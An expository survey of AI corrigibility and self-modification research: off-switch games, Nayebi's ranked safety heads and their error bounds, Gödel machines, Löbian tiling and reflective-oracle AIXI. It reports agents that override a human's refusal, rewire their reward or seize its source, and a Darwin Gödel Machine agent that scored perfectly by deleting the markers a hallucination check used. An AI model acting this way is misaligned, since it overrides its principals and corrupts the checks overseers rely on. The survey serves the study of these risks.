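In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for deleting the files is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code yields:

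| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, a human with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 to her on average. One with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the human's answers stay the same and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking a perfectly rational human, even though both want the same thing and neither has any false beliefs.

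Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, even if neither knows the full state of the world. If instead the assistant knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a human who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. When she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

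Communication helps if the assistant can report everything it has observed, because always deferring is then optimal again. But Garber and colleagues construct games with limited communication in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They also consider a human who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to defer. Giving her more information can lower the average payoff, so an assistant may prefer to keep her less informed.

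Bypassing the human isn't obviously bad in these games, since it gives her a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues reply that the payoff may leave out part of what she cares about. They assume that feedback itself doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round.

*Human Control* gives a different condition on information. It proves that an agent learning human preferences never keeps running when a vigilant human would have asked it to stop, if, among other conditions, the agent knows what the human has observed and the human never requests shutdown needlessly. Incentives are even less predictable with several agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two agents that can each ask a human for supervision. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, in some cases one of them asks more as the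 human becomes less rational.

### An assistant that hears no and books anyway

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information, which shows that an agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI agents may not meet the theorem's conditions, and that deferring is riskier than learning even if they do.

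Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information because it might be misled, and an agent with a credal set may refuse it too. Exact Bayesian updating also takes more computation than any realistic agent can do, so a sensible agent should allow for the possibility that it will update wrongly. Neth points out that however small this possibility is, there is some decision in which the agent should turn down free information.

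The argument about deferring uses an AI assistant called Rob, who can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking it is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are always accurate. If they are wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she deceives herself, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Rob therefore books without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

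Rob would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then deciding for himself. But at an error rate of 2%, he would book the hotel even if she said no. He would then think it 84% likely that she dislikes it, but she can lose at most 10 by staying there and might gain as much as 90. Deferring to Alice differs from learning from her because it commits Rob to doing what she says.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer if his prior is reasonable. *The Veto Variable* cites earlier work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that when humans are imperfectly rational, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can do better for them than one that obeys every order. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

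Another reply is that failures to defer might be very rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible, for example if an AI adopted a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange. Designers also couldn't safely make Rob ignore the possibility of misleading signals, because an assistant that understood people so poorly would do badly at many other tasks.

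Neth's objection is convincing against a guarantee that the robot will always defer. In the hotel example, Alice can lose at most 10 according to Rob's prior, so the result isn't alarming unless the prior is wrong about how bad things could get, as with the sign error in Carey's game.

### An impossibility result for a single reward

Deference in the off-switch game comes from uncertainty, so it weakens when the agent becomes confident. Designers could instead make deference a goal that outranks the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does this with a utility function that compares options by task value only if they are equally good on shutdown. The paper assumes that errors affect only the task part of this function.

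Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also ranks deference above the task but allows for errors in every part. The paper begins with an argument that an ordinary reward isn't enough. It considers an agent that sees only part of the state of its environment, knows how the environment works, and maximises a discounted sum of rewards. The environment has three special features:

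- an action that switches the agent off, after which every reward is 0
- an action that rewires the reward, so that the agent receives a constant amount from then on, more than twice the largest genuine reward
- catastrophic states that humans want to avoid but that give the agent positive rewards

No reward function makes such an agent meet all of Soares and colleagues' 2015 conditions for corrigibility in every environment of this kind. The agent won't switch itself off if it expects a positive total reward from continuing. It will also rewire its reward whenever it can. For example, if the largest genuine reward is 1, the rewired reward is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9, rewiring yields a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while genuine rewards yield at most 10. And if the agent can reach a valuable resource only through a catastrophic state, it will go through that state.

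The result covers every reward function, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. The catastrophic states give positive rewards by definition, and the agent counts rewired rewards as real ones. An agent that judged its plans by its original reward function would not have this reason to rewire it.

### Five ranked scores

Nayebi's agent adds up five scores, called heads, and gives the safety heads more weight than the task. In the weights below, the task score lies between −1 and 1, and the low-impact score is either 0 or −1:

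| Head | Score | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting directly or switching itself off | 34 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch works as well as before, down to −1 if it doesn't | 20 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything it says is true, −1 otherwise | 17 |
| Low impact | 0 if it leaves a set of other goals as achievable as before, −1 if it doesn't | 12 |
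| Task | −1 to +1 | 1 |

In general, if the task score lies between −B and B and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is c, the weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease down the table and satisfy:

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Nayebi proves that in a single round of the partially observable off-switch game, such an assistant always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps its impact as low as possible, and pursues its task only within these limits. With the example weights, waiting is always better than acting directly. An assistant that waits gets at least 34 − 17 − 12 − 1 = 4, even if it lies, has a high impact and fails at its task, while one that acts directly gets at most −34 + 17 + 1 = −16.

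This comparison doesn't use the assistant's beliefs about the human or about u, so a bad prior can't stop the assistant from deferring, but it would also defer to the toddler in the car. In the file-deletion game, the assistant would always ask. If it could also tell the human which type of code it had, they would average 2, more than the 1.75 that the best assistant gets without messages.

Corrigibility alone therefore doesn't make the assistant useful. If acting yields −2, switching off yields −1 and the human approves everything, a perfectly corrigible assistant acts and earns −2. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi adds two assumptions from *Human Control*. The human must switch the assistant off whenever she expects that to be better than letting it act, and switching it off must not be harmful on average.

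The agent escapes the impossibility result because the sum of its five heads rewards waiting directly and because nothing in the one-round game lets it rewrite its scores. Having several goals would not be enough alone, since the heads still add up to one number. Nayebi expects designers to hard-wire the heads, and the version published in February 2026 adds a penalty for changing them. That version also measures impact against what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing, whereas the earlier version assumed that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged. The new baseline is more sensible, but it requires the assistant to predict how the world would develop without it, so the physical dynamics matter again.

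### Heads learned with error

In practice, a designer would have to train the heads, and the assistant wouldn't plan perfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total, and let ε_ctrl be the most that the assistant could gain in true total by choosing a better policy. Nayebi proves that the probability of a failure in one round, meaning that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact, is at most

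(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

Each of the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ is the smallest increase in the true total when the assistant replaces a failure of that kind with safe behaviour. With the example weights, the margins are 20, 20 and 10, so the first factor is 0.2. If both errors are 0.1, the probability of failure is at most 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

The proof uses the margins to bound the probability P that the assistant acts without approval. If the assistant always waited instead, its true total would rise by at least 20P. A nearly optimal policy can't be improved by much, so P must be small. The same argument applies to lies and high-impact behaviour.

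Nobody can measure ε_ctrl directly, because it refers to the true total. A designer could instead measure how far the assistant falls short of the best learned total, and the same reasoning would give a bound with 2ε_model in place of 4ε_model. Keeping errors to 0.1 is also demanding, since the total can range from −84 to 52. Multiplying every weight by ten would increase the margins, but also the effect of each head's errors by the same factor.

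### Which errors the bound counts

The abstract of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* describes heads learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average over data. The theorems require a much stronger condition, because they define ε_model as the largest error over all possible histories, including any that never appeared in the training data.

The difference matters because an agent that maximises a learned score favours cases where the score is too high. Suppose the learned total is exactly right for all but one in a million training histories, and 100 too high for that one. The mean-squared error is 100²/1,000,000 = 0.01, so the typical error is 0.1. But the largest error is 100, which makes the bound on the probability of failure at least 0.2 × 400 = 80. This bound is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. If the assistant acts without approval in the exceptional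 history, the true total might be −16 and the learned total 84. No history in which the assistant waits has a true total above 52, so the assistant will act without approval whenever it can.

A low average error on training data therefore isn't enough to apply the theorem. The data would have to cover every kind of situation the assistant could get into, or the designer would need another reason to think that the heads generalise to the rest. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain to be solved and regards them as ordinary machine-learning problems, but here one gap in the data can remove the whole guarantee.

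### Many rounds

Nayebi extends the bound to games with many rounds, in which the assistant may also create other agents that inherit its heads. The bound becomes much weaker. The margins must outweigh everything that could happen in later rounds. Unless the rewards are capped, this requires a discount factor γ below 1/2, or below 1/3 with an impact score like the one in the example, so the assistant must give very little weight to the future.

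The bound also contains the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the sum is about 73,000, so the errors must be tiny for the bound to be informative.

The many-round theorem also uses a meter, from 0 to 1, of how much control the humans have lost. If the assistant never fails, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For ten rounds and λ = 0.9, this bound is a weak 96%. The guarantee that the human benefits is also weak. In one round, it can hold if the safe assistant's average task score is above zero, but in many rounds, Nayebi can establish it only if that score is as high as the task allows in every safe history.

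### Agents that someone has modified

An attacker might overwrite the agent's utility heads, so we would want a way to check whether the altered agent is still corrigible. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and does something catastrophic if P stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent will misbehave could also tell whether P ever stops, which no program can do in general. The result holds even if the checker has the full source code of both the agent and its environment.

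The theorem rules out a checker that works for every agent, including any agent an attacker might leave behind, though it still allows for a proof that a particular agent is safe. Nayebi shows that the result holds even if the checker can use records from current methods for supervising AI systems, such as debates between AIs.

The difficulty disappears if the checker considers only a fixed number of steps, because it can run the agent for that many steps and watch what it does. If both the agent and its environment are deterministic, one run is enough. For agents that behave randomly, Nayebi proposes estimating how often violations occur and declaring the agent safe if the estimate is below one quarter. This test would usually pass an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten, although the theorem defines a safe agent as one with zero probability of misbehaving within those steps.

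## Self-modification justified by proof

No program can judge every possible rewrite of itself, but a self-modifying agent could limit itself to rewrites that it can prove are improvements. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that does this by running two programs side by side. One interacts with the environment and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for replacement software, together with a proof that switching to it gives higher expected utility than keeping the current software. When the search finds such a pair, the machine switches. The replacement can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

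### What the machine knows at the start

The proofs start from six groups of axioms, which the designer supplies:

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory |
| Initial state | The exact software the machine starts with |
| Rewards | What computations and outputs cost, and which inputs count as reward |
| Environment | How inputs may depend on the machine's earlier outputs |
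| Uncertainty | Standard mathematics, including probability theory |
| Utility | The goal, such as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life |

The hardware and initial-state axioms give the machine its own complete source code and an exact description of the computer that runs it. The environment axioms may describe a world the machine can predict completely, but they can also be much weaker and specify only that inputs come from some unknown computable probability distribution. The machine can also learn, because one of its instructions reads part of its memory, including recent inputs, and adds the contents to a proof as an established fact.

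Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite is globally optimal, meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the search to find something else. This follows almost directly from what the machine has to prove. Suppose the current software would earn 10 if it never changed, and the search has found a replacement that would earn 12. If the search would soon find another replacement that would earn 15, then keeping the current software is worth about 15, because that software includes the search. The machine can't prove that switching now for 12 is better than waiting, so it keeps searching.

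"Higher utility" means higher according to the axioms, and consistent axioms can be false. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the best plan is to press a lever forever, and simple axioms let the machine prove quickly that it should abandon its slow preparations and start pressing. Suppose the real lever stops giving reward after a hundred presses. The axioms are still consistent and the proof valid, but the machine may have deleted the software it now needs.

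The first rewrite could also take an extremely long time to find. The searcher tries programs that write proofs and gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets 10⁻²⁰ of the time, so the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. This factor counts as a constant in Schmidhuber's efficiency theorem because it doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

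### What weak axioms can prove

Suppose a Gödel machine bets on the coin machine, winning $1 for each correct bet and losing $1 for each wrong one. Its current software always bets on tails. A possible replacement bets on whichever side has come up more often, and so far 550 of 1,000 tosses have landed heads.

If the machine's axioms are that the coin has a fixed bias and that all biases were equally likely at first, it can prove that the next toss has about a 55% chance of landing heads. The replacement then has an expected gain of 10 cents on that toss and the current software has an expected loss of 10 cents, so the machine has good grounds for switching.

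If the axioms specify only that the chance of heads stays between 40% and 60% and may drift, the machine can't use the record to prove anything about the next toss. The replacement might win or lose an average of 20 cents, and the machine can't prove that either program is better. Schmidhuber also allows utility functions that measure the worst case. With one of these, the machine could prove that it should stop betting.

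With weaker axioms, the machine can prove even less. If the axioms allow every computable environment and don't assign probabilities to them, then almost any change in the machine's behaviour leads to a worse outcome in at least one permitted environment.

One objection is that formal proof makes little sense in an uncertain world. Schmidhuber correctly replies that the machine can have the axioms of probability theory, but those axioms only determine how to combine probabilities. The environment axioms have to supply the initial probabilities.

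He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, and that in some environments it will never find a provable rewrite. He adds that people couldn't do much in such cases either. That claim is less convincing, since engineers often adopt a change only because it worked in tests.

Schmidhuber also argues that the machine won't swap its utility function for one that would give it enormous rewards, since it would first have to prove that the swap is good according to its current one. This is an advantage over the agent in Nayebi's impossibility result, which counts rewired rewards as genuine. But Schmidhuber's standard utility function adds up reward signals that arrive as inputs, so a machine with good enough axioms might prove that it should seize the device that sends them.

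### Why an agent can't simply trust its copy

A Gödel machine's replacement will usually search for proofs too, so its value depends on the rewrites it makes later. Schmidhuber notes that any proof in favour of a replacement also covers those later rewrites. But to find such a proof, the machine has to establish that whatever the replacement proves will be true. Even his example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher seems to require this, because finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good.

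*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes the difficulty, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling* agents approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule and axioms.

1. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if its safety is provable.
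2. To approve the successor, the agent also needs to prove, for every action the successor might take, that if the action is provably safe, then it is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove this conditional only for actions that they already prove safe.
4. If the axioms are sound, they don't prove that a dangerous action is safe. The agent therefore can't prove the conditional for dangerous actions, and it can't approve the successor.

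The agent may well be able to prove that an action is dangerous. But to prove that its successor won't take that action, the agent would have to prove that no proof of the action's safety exists. That would amount to proving its own axioms consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible.

Stronger axioms help for a limited number of generations. If an agent's axioms include the claim that everything Peano Arithmetic proves is true, the agent can approve a successor that reasons in Peano Arithmetic, but that successor can't approve a copy of itself. With three such layers of axioms, an agent could have three generations of successors, each with a weaker proof system than its predecessor.

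Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, proposes a remedy that doesn't weaken the successors. A program proves that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving directly that its successor is safe. Call a program "good" if it does nothing harmful itself and accepts only successors that are *provably* good. Suppose a program's only action is to accept a successor when it finds a proof that the successor is good. It is clear from the code that the program never accepts a successor without such a proof, so it is easy to prove that the program is good, and it accepts a copy of itself. If the definition had required successors to be good rather than provably good, the program would have needed the conditional in step 2 again.

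The remedy is only partial. The program has proved that each generation will have a proof about the next, but it can't conclude from this that the hundredth generation is harmless. People who trust the axioms can draw that conclusion by reasoning through the generations one at a time.

Löb's theorem blocks step 2 even if the agent has the full source code of its world and its successor. The agent can use the code to avoid this obstacle only if it can work out everything the successor will do. For instance, if the successor will face just three known situations, the agent can check the successor's action in each one and doesn't need to trust its proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted results that also cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict, a requirement they call the Vingean principle.

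The agent needs a known world because it acts only on proofs of safety. If it has only probabilities, it can prove hardly any action safe, so it would do almost nothing even if it trusted its successor completely. It could instead look for proofs about expected utility, which require only axioms about probabilities, but Löb's theorem applies to those proofs too.

### Trusting later beliefs

As Demski and colleagues recount, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, presented an algorithm that learns probabilities for mathematical statements. It works like a market, setting a price each day for a ticket that pays $1 if a given statement is true, while a theorem prover gradually settles more statements. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficient strategy from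 making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

For the coin machine that follows the digits of pi, a ticket on heads in round 10³⁰ should cost about 50 cents until the algorithm can calculate the digit. If the algorithm kept pricing tickets like this at 60 cents, a trader could sell many of them and profit on average.

The algorithm also has a self-trust property. Conditional on its price for a statement being above 90 cents on a certain later day, its price for that statement today is at least about 90 cents. If this conditional price were 60 cents, a trader could buy such tickets now and sell them later at a profit. Self-trust does not require computing the later prices in advance or proving that the algorithm's axioms are consistent. The property holds only approximately, and only in the limit of a long sequence of statements, with no useful bound on how long that takes.

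It also concerns beliefs, not actions. A ticket pays out the same whoever buys it, but an agent in an unknown environment sees only the results of what it does. The agent might trust its future opinion about whether a bridge is safe and still never cross the bridge to find out, or cross once and fall. Trusting its later beliefs also doesn't mean it can trust its later goals.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* tries to build on logical induction. It assumes that if the agent is going to take action 4, the expected utility of "I take an action" equals the expected utility of action 4. A logical inductor probably satisfies this, because traders can profit from any difference once the agent has acted. But bets on an action's consequences are called off if the agent doesn't take it, so traders have no such incentive to correct prices for untried actions.

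Updateless agents have a further problem because they rely on their earliest beliefs. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then.

### Tiling with probabilities

The tiling theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched in 2025 are about UDT agents that maximise expected utility. In the most informative one, the agent chooses its action for each situation separately, and a self-modifying action fixes in advance what it will do in one other situation. By this theorem, the agent never strictly prefers such an action to the best action that leaves the other choice open.

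For example, suppose a robot can lock in its response to tomorrow's alarm, and it currently estimates that the best response is worth 8. It doesn't know which response it will choose tomorrow, but it knows it will choose by maximising expected utility, and it expects the choice to be worth at least 8. It therefore gains nothing by locking in a response today.

This proof relies mainly on the assumption that the robot is confident in tomorrow's choice. Demski and colleagues consider this assumption too strong, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that the environment doesn't reward or punish self-modification itself, and that the agent's separate choices don't interfere with each other.

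That last assumption can fail. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button twice, and someone erases its memory of the first press before the second. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press has less than a one-third chance of being green, it presses red. Such an agent might want to modify itself into one that chooses both presses together.

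The theorem assumes that the agent has a probability distribution and a general understanding of how it makes decisions, but not that it knows its world's source code. The distribution can even be badly wrong, because every assumption is about what the agent believes. If an agent's mistaken beliefs satisfy the assumptions, it still has no reason to modify itself, even to replace a bad prior.

*Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later draft, replaces the assumption about tomorrow's choice with learning. It shows that if the agent underestimates the value of that choice by at most ε, its preference for self-modification is also at most ε. The draft also argues that the average preference shrinks to zero over time for an agent that learns by testing hypotheses about what its actions earn.

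This requires either assumptions about how the agent's choices interact or a commitment to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often. With that commitment, the average reward for each combination must also stay constant. The agent doesn't have to try the self-modifications themselves, because it can behave the same way without changing its code.

An average can hide some bad rounds, however. An agent that strongly preferred self-modification in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would do so in only 11 of the first 1,024 rounds, and the fraction would keep falling towards zero. But one such round is enough for a permanent change. Demski and colleagues add that an agent can't learn how good permanent self-modifications are, because it never sees all their consequences in a finite time.

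### Testing instead of proving

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues built learners that tested their self-modifications and undid those that didn't lead to faster reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, return to testing and use language models to write the changes. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. In each iteration, the system selects agents from an archive, and each edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Agents with modest scores can stay because their descendants may do better.

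After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The language model didn't change, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better editing tools and a step that compares several solutions.

Zhang and colleagues gave up the guarantee that every rewrite is an improvement. A new agent may be worse than its parent, and a test may not reveal this. If 80 agents each had a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each attempted 200 tasks, the best score would typically be 58% or 59% by luck alone. Luck can't explain a rise of 30 points, but it can easily rank the wrong agent first when several are about equally good.

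A benchmark score also doesn't measure how well an agent will improve itself later, which a Gödel machine's proof has to take into account. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine that judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. An agent that scores 35% but whose descendants average 48% would rank above one that scores 40% but whose descendants average 42%. This ranking approximates what a Gödel machine would prove, but it is estimated from a sample of descendants.

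The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change the outer procedure that maintains the archive and selects the parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the older Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and they have improved performance in several domains.

Testing requires no axioms about the environment, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything about its own code. But the results depend on the quality of the tests. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check used to detect these claims. A Gödel machine would have needed to prove that this change raised its utility, but it could have done so if its utility function had been the same score.

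## Learning a world that contains the learner

A Gödel machine can prove only what its environment axioms support. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has no such axioms. It starts with a prior over every environment that a computer program could simulate, learns which ones fit its experience, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It doesn't need its world's source code, but its guarantees require the true environment to be in its hypothesis class, which doesn't include worlds containing another AIXI.

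### How AIXI learns

On each turn, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It chooses the action in three steps:

1. It gives every environment a prior weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
2. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the environment gave to the percepts so far, given AIXI's actions.
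3. It uses these weights to average the future reward of every possible plan, and takes the first action of the best plan.

An environment with a 20-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. This prior also limits how badly AIXI can predict. If the true environment needs 1,000 bits, AIXI's total surprise at its percepts over its whole life is, on average, at most 1,000 bits more than that of someone who knows the true program.

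The limit applies only to percepts that follow AIXI's own actions, and AIXI may never take the most informative actions. Suppose its prior assigns 10% to the true environment, where pressing a red button gives a reward of 0.5 per turn and pressing a green one gives 1. The other 90% goes to an environment where red also gives 0.5, but pressing green makes every reward 0 from that turn on. AIXI expects 0.1 per turn from switching to green and 0.5 from pressing red, so it presses red. Both environments give the same reward for red, so its credences never change and it presses red forever.

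Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic, after 2015 work by Jan Leike and Hutter. Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behaviour depends heavily on its prior, which depends on the programming language that determines K. If the punishing environment has a very short program in that language, it gets most of the weight. AIXI has a grain of truth in either case, so realizability alone doesn't make it act well.

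### Two AIXIs in one world

When two AIXIs play a game, each one's environment consists of the game and the other AIXI. AIXI is incomputable, so no program can simulate either environment, and each agent's prior gives its true environment zero weight. The theorem on merging opinions therefore doesn't apply. The two agents might still learn to predict each other in some games, but nothing guarantees it.

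Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't solve the problem. Suppose player 1 adds player 2's policy to its hypotheses. Player 1 now has different beliefs, so it may have a different best policy, which player 2's class may not contain. If player 2 adds that policy, its own best policy may change, and so on. The players need a class that already contains the best policies for agents who use that class as their hypotheses.

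In 1993, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described a small class like this for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 may want to start in round 9, and that strategy is in the class too. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with a grain of truth about one another eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. But later impossibility results suggested that no rich class of strategies would work.

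### An oracle for questions about its own users

A halting oracle answers questions about ordinary programs, but questions about programs that use the oracle need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced the *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. Given a program, an input and a number p, it answers yes if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability equals p, it may answer at random.

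The random answers prevent a paradox. A program can obtain its own text by quining, ask the oracle about itself, and do the opposite of what the oracle predicts:

```
def contrary():
    if oracle(contrary, 0.5) == "yes": return 0
    else: return 1
```

The oracle has to answer by flipping a fair coin. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and at that probability the oracle may give either answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so it would be wrong in both cases. Answering yes 60% of the time also fails, because the program would then output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would have to answer no every time.

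The oracle also has to handle programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. The missing 0.2 can be divided between the two outputs in any way, and the oracle's answers don't reveal whether the program stops.

### How the agent gets into its own class

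With such an oracle, one can build a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include worlds that contain the agent itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the construction in detail. The agent's hypothesis class consists of every environment that a program with access to the oracle can generate. Even programs that get stuck correspond to complete environments, because the oracle fills in the missing probabilities.

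The agent can find any of these environments' probabilities by bisection, asking whether the probability is above one half, then above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about 0.001 wide. The agent never has to run the program it is asking about, so two agents that model each other don't simulate each other endlessly. By averaging over all the environments, the agent can calculate the expected reward of each action to any precision.

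It still has to choose between actions, and approximate values can't show whether two actions are exactly tied. The agent therefore constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of the first action − value of the second + 1)

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. With values of 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either action is best.

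A program with the oracle can carry out every step of this procedure, so the agent is itself such a program. A world made of computable rules and several of these agents is also such a program, so it belongs to the class of worlds that each agent considers.

### Learning to play a known game

The first convergence result of Wyeth and colleagues concerns a known game repeated forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and starts with a prior that gives some weight to every strategy a program with the oracle can compute. Each player treats the others' strategies as independent and always plays a best reply to its beliefs. However small the allowed error, play eventually becomes and stays close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium, with probability one.

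In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other if they differ. If the players care almost only about the current round, they end up choosing sides nearly at random. This is surprising because a Bayesian player never has to randomise, and is willing to only when both sides have exactly the same expected value.

In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young used this fact to argue that such players generally can't learn to predict each other. If the payoffs shift by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range, an exact tie has probability zero. Both players then play predictably, and at least one misses a chance to win.

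The class of games here is countable, so it doesn't contain arbitrary disturbances, and the oracle can produce exact ties. Programs that never stop have some weight in each player's prior, and the oracle determines what predictions they are treated as making. It can therefore adjust the players' beliefs so that both sides of the coin have the same value. This answers the mathematical objection, but the tie comes from the oracle, not from anything the players have observed.

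### When the game is unknown

The 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein was the first to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a rich class, and it focused on unknown games. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, say it didn't fully formulate or prove the result for Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games. Their newer paper does both, and also extends the construction to players with different sets of actions.

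In an unknown game, a player may not know at first that other players exist. A Bayesian player might never explore, like the one that never presses the green button. The theorem therefore uses *Thompson sampling*. The player draws one environment at random according to its current credences, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. If the agent with the buttons did this, it would draw the true environment one time in ten and press green.

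The player has to keep each draw long enough to carry out a plan, so it follows the draw until the remaining rewards carry only a fraction ε of the total discount weight. If a reward loses 10% of its value with every turn of delay, this takes 7 turns for ε = 0.5 and 44 turns for ε = 0.01. Over time, ε shrinks towards zero, so the player tries out longer and longer plans.

The theorem says that for any margin, however small, the probability that each player's policy is within that margin of a best reply tends to one. Its main conditions are:

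- A program with the oracle can generate the game, and all the players use the same oracle.
- Each player's prior covers every environment that such programs can generate, and its weights add up to one.
- The players can calculate their prior weights and how much they discount the future.

The same set of strategies works for every computable game, so nobody has to give the players the rules or one another's code.

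But the theorem measures success from wherever a player is. If exploration destroys a player's chances of any further reward, every later policy earns nothing, so the player's own policy counts as a best reply. An agent that pressed green in the punishing environment would be in this position. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence and doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach.

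### Treating actions as data

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version of AIXI that keeps ordinary programs as hypotheses and learns about its own actions in the same way as its percepts. They call it joint AIXI. Each program generates the whole history of alternating actions and percepts, so an action counts as evidence because it raises the weight of the programs that predicted it.

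Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so its actions come from outside its hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple test environment in which each percept is a copy of the action before it.

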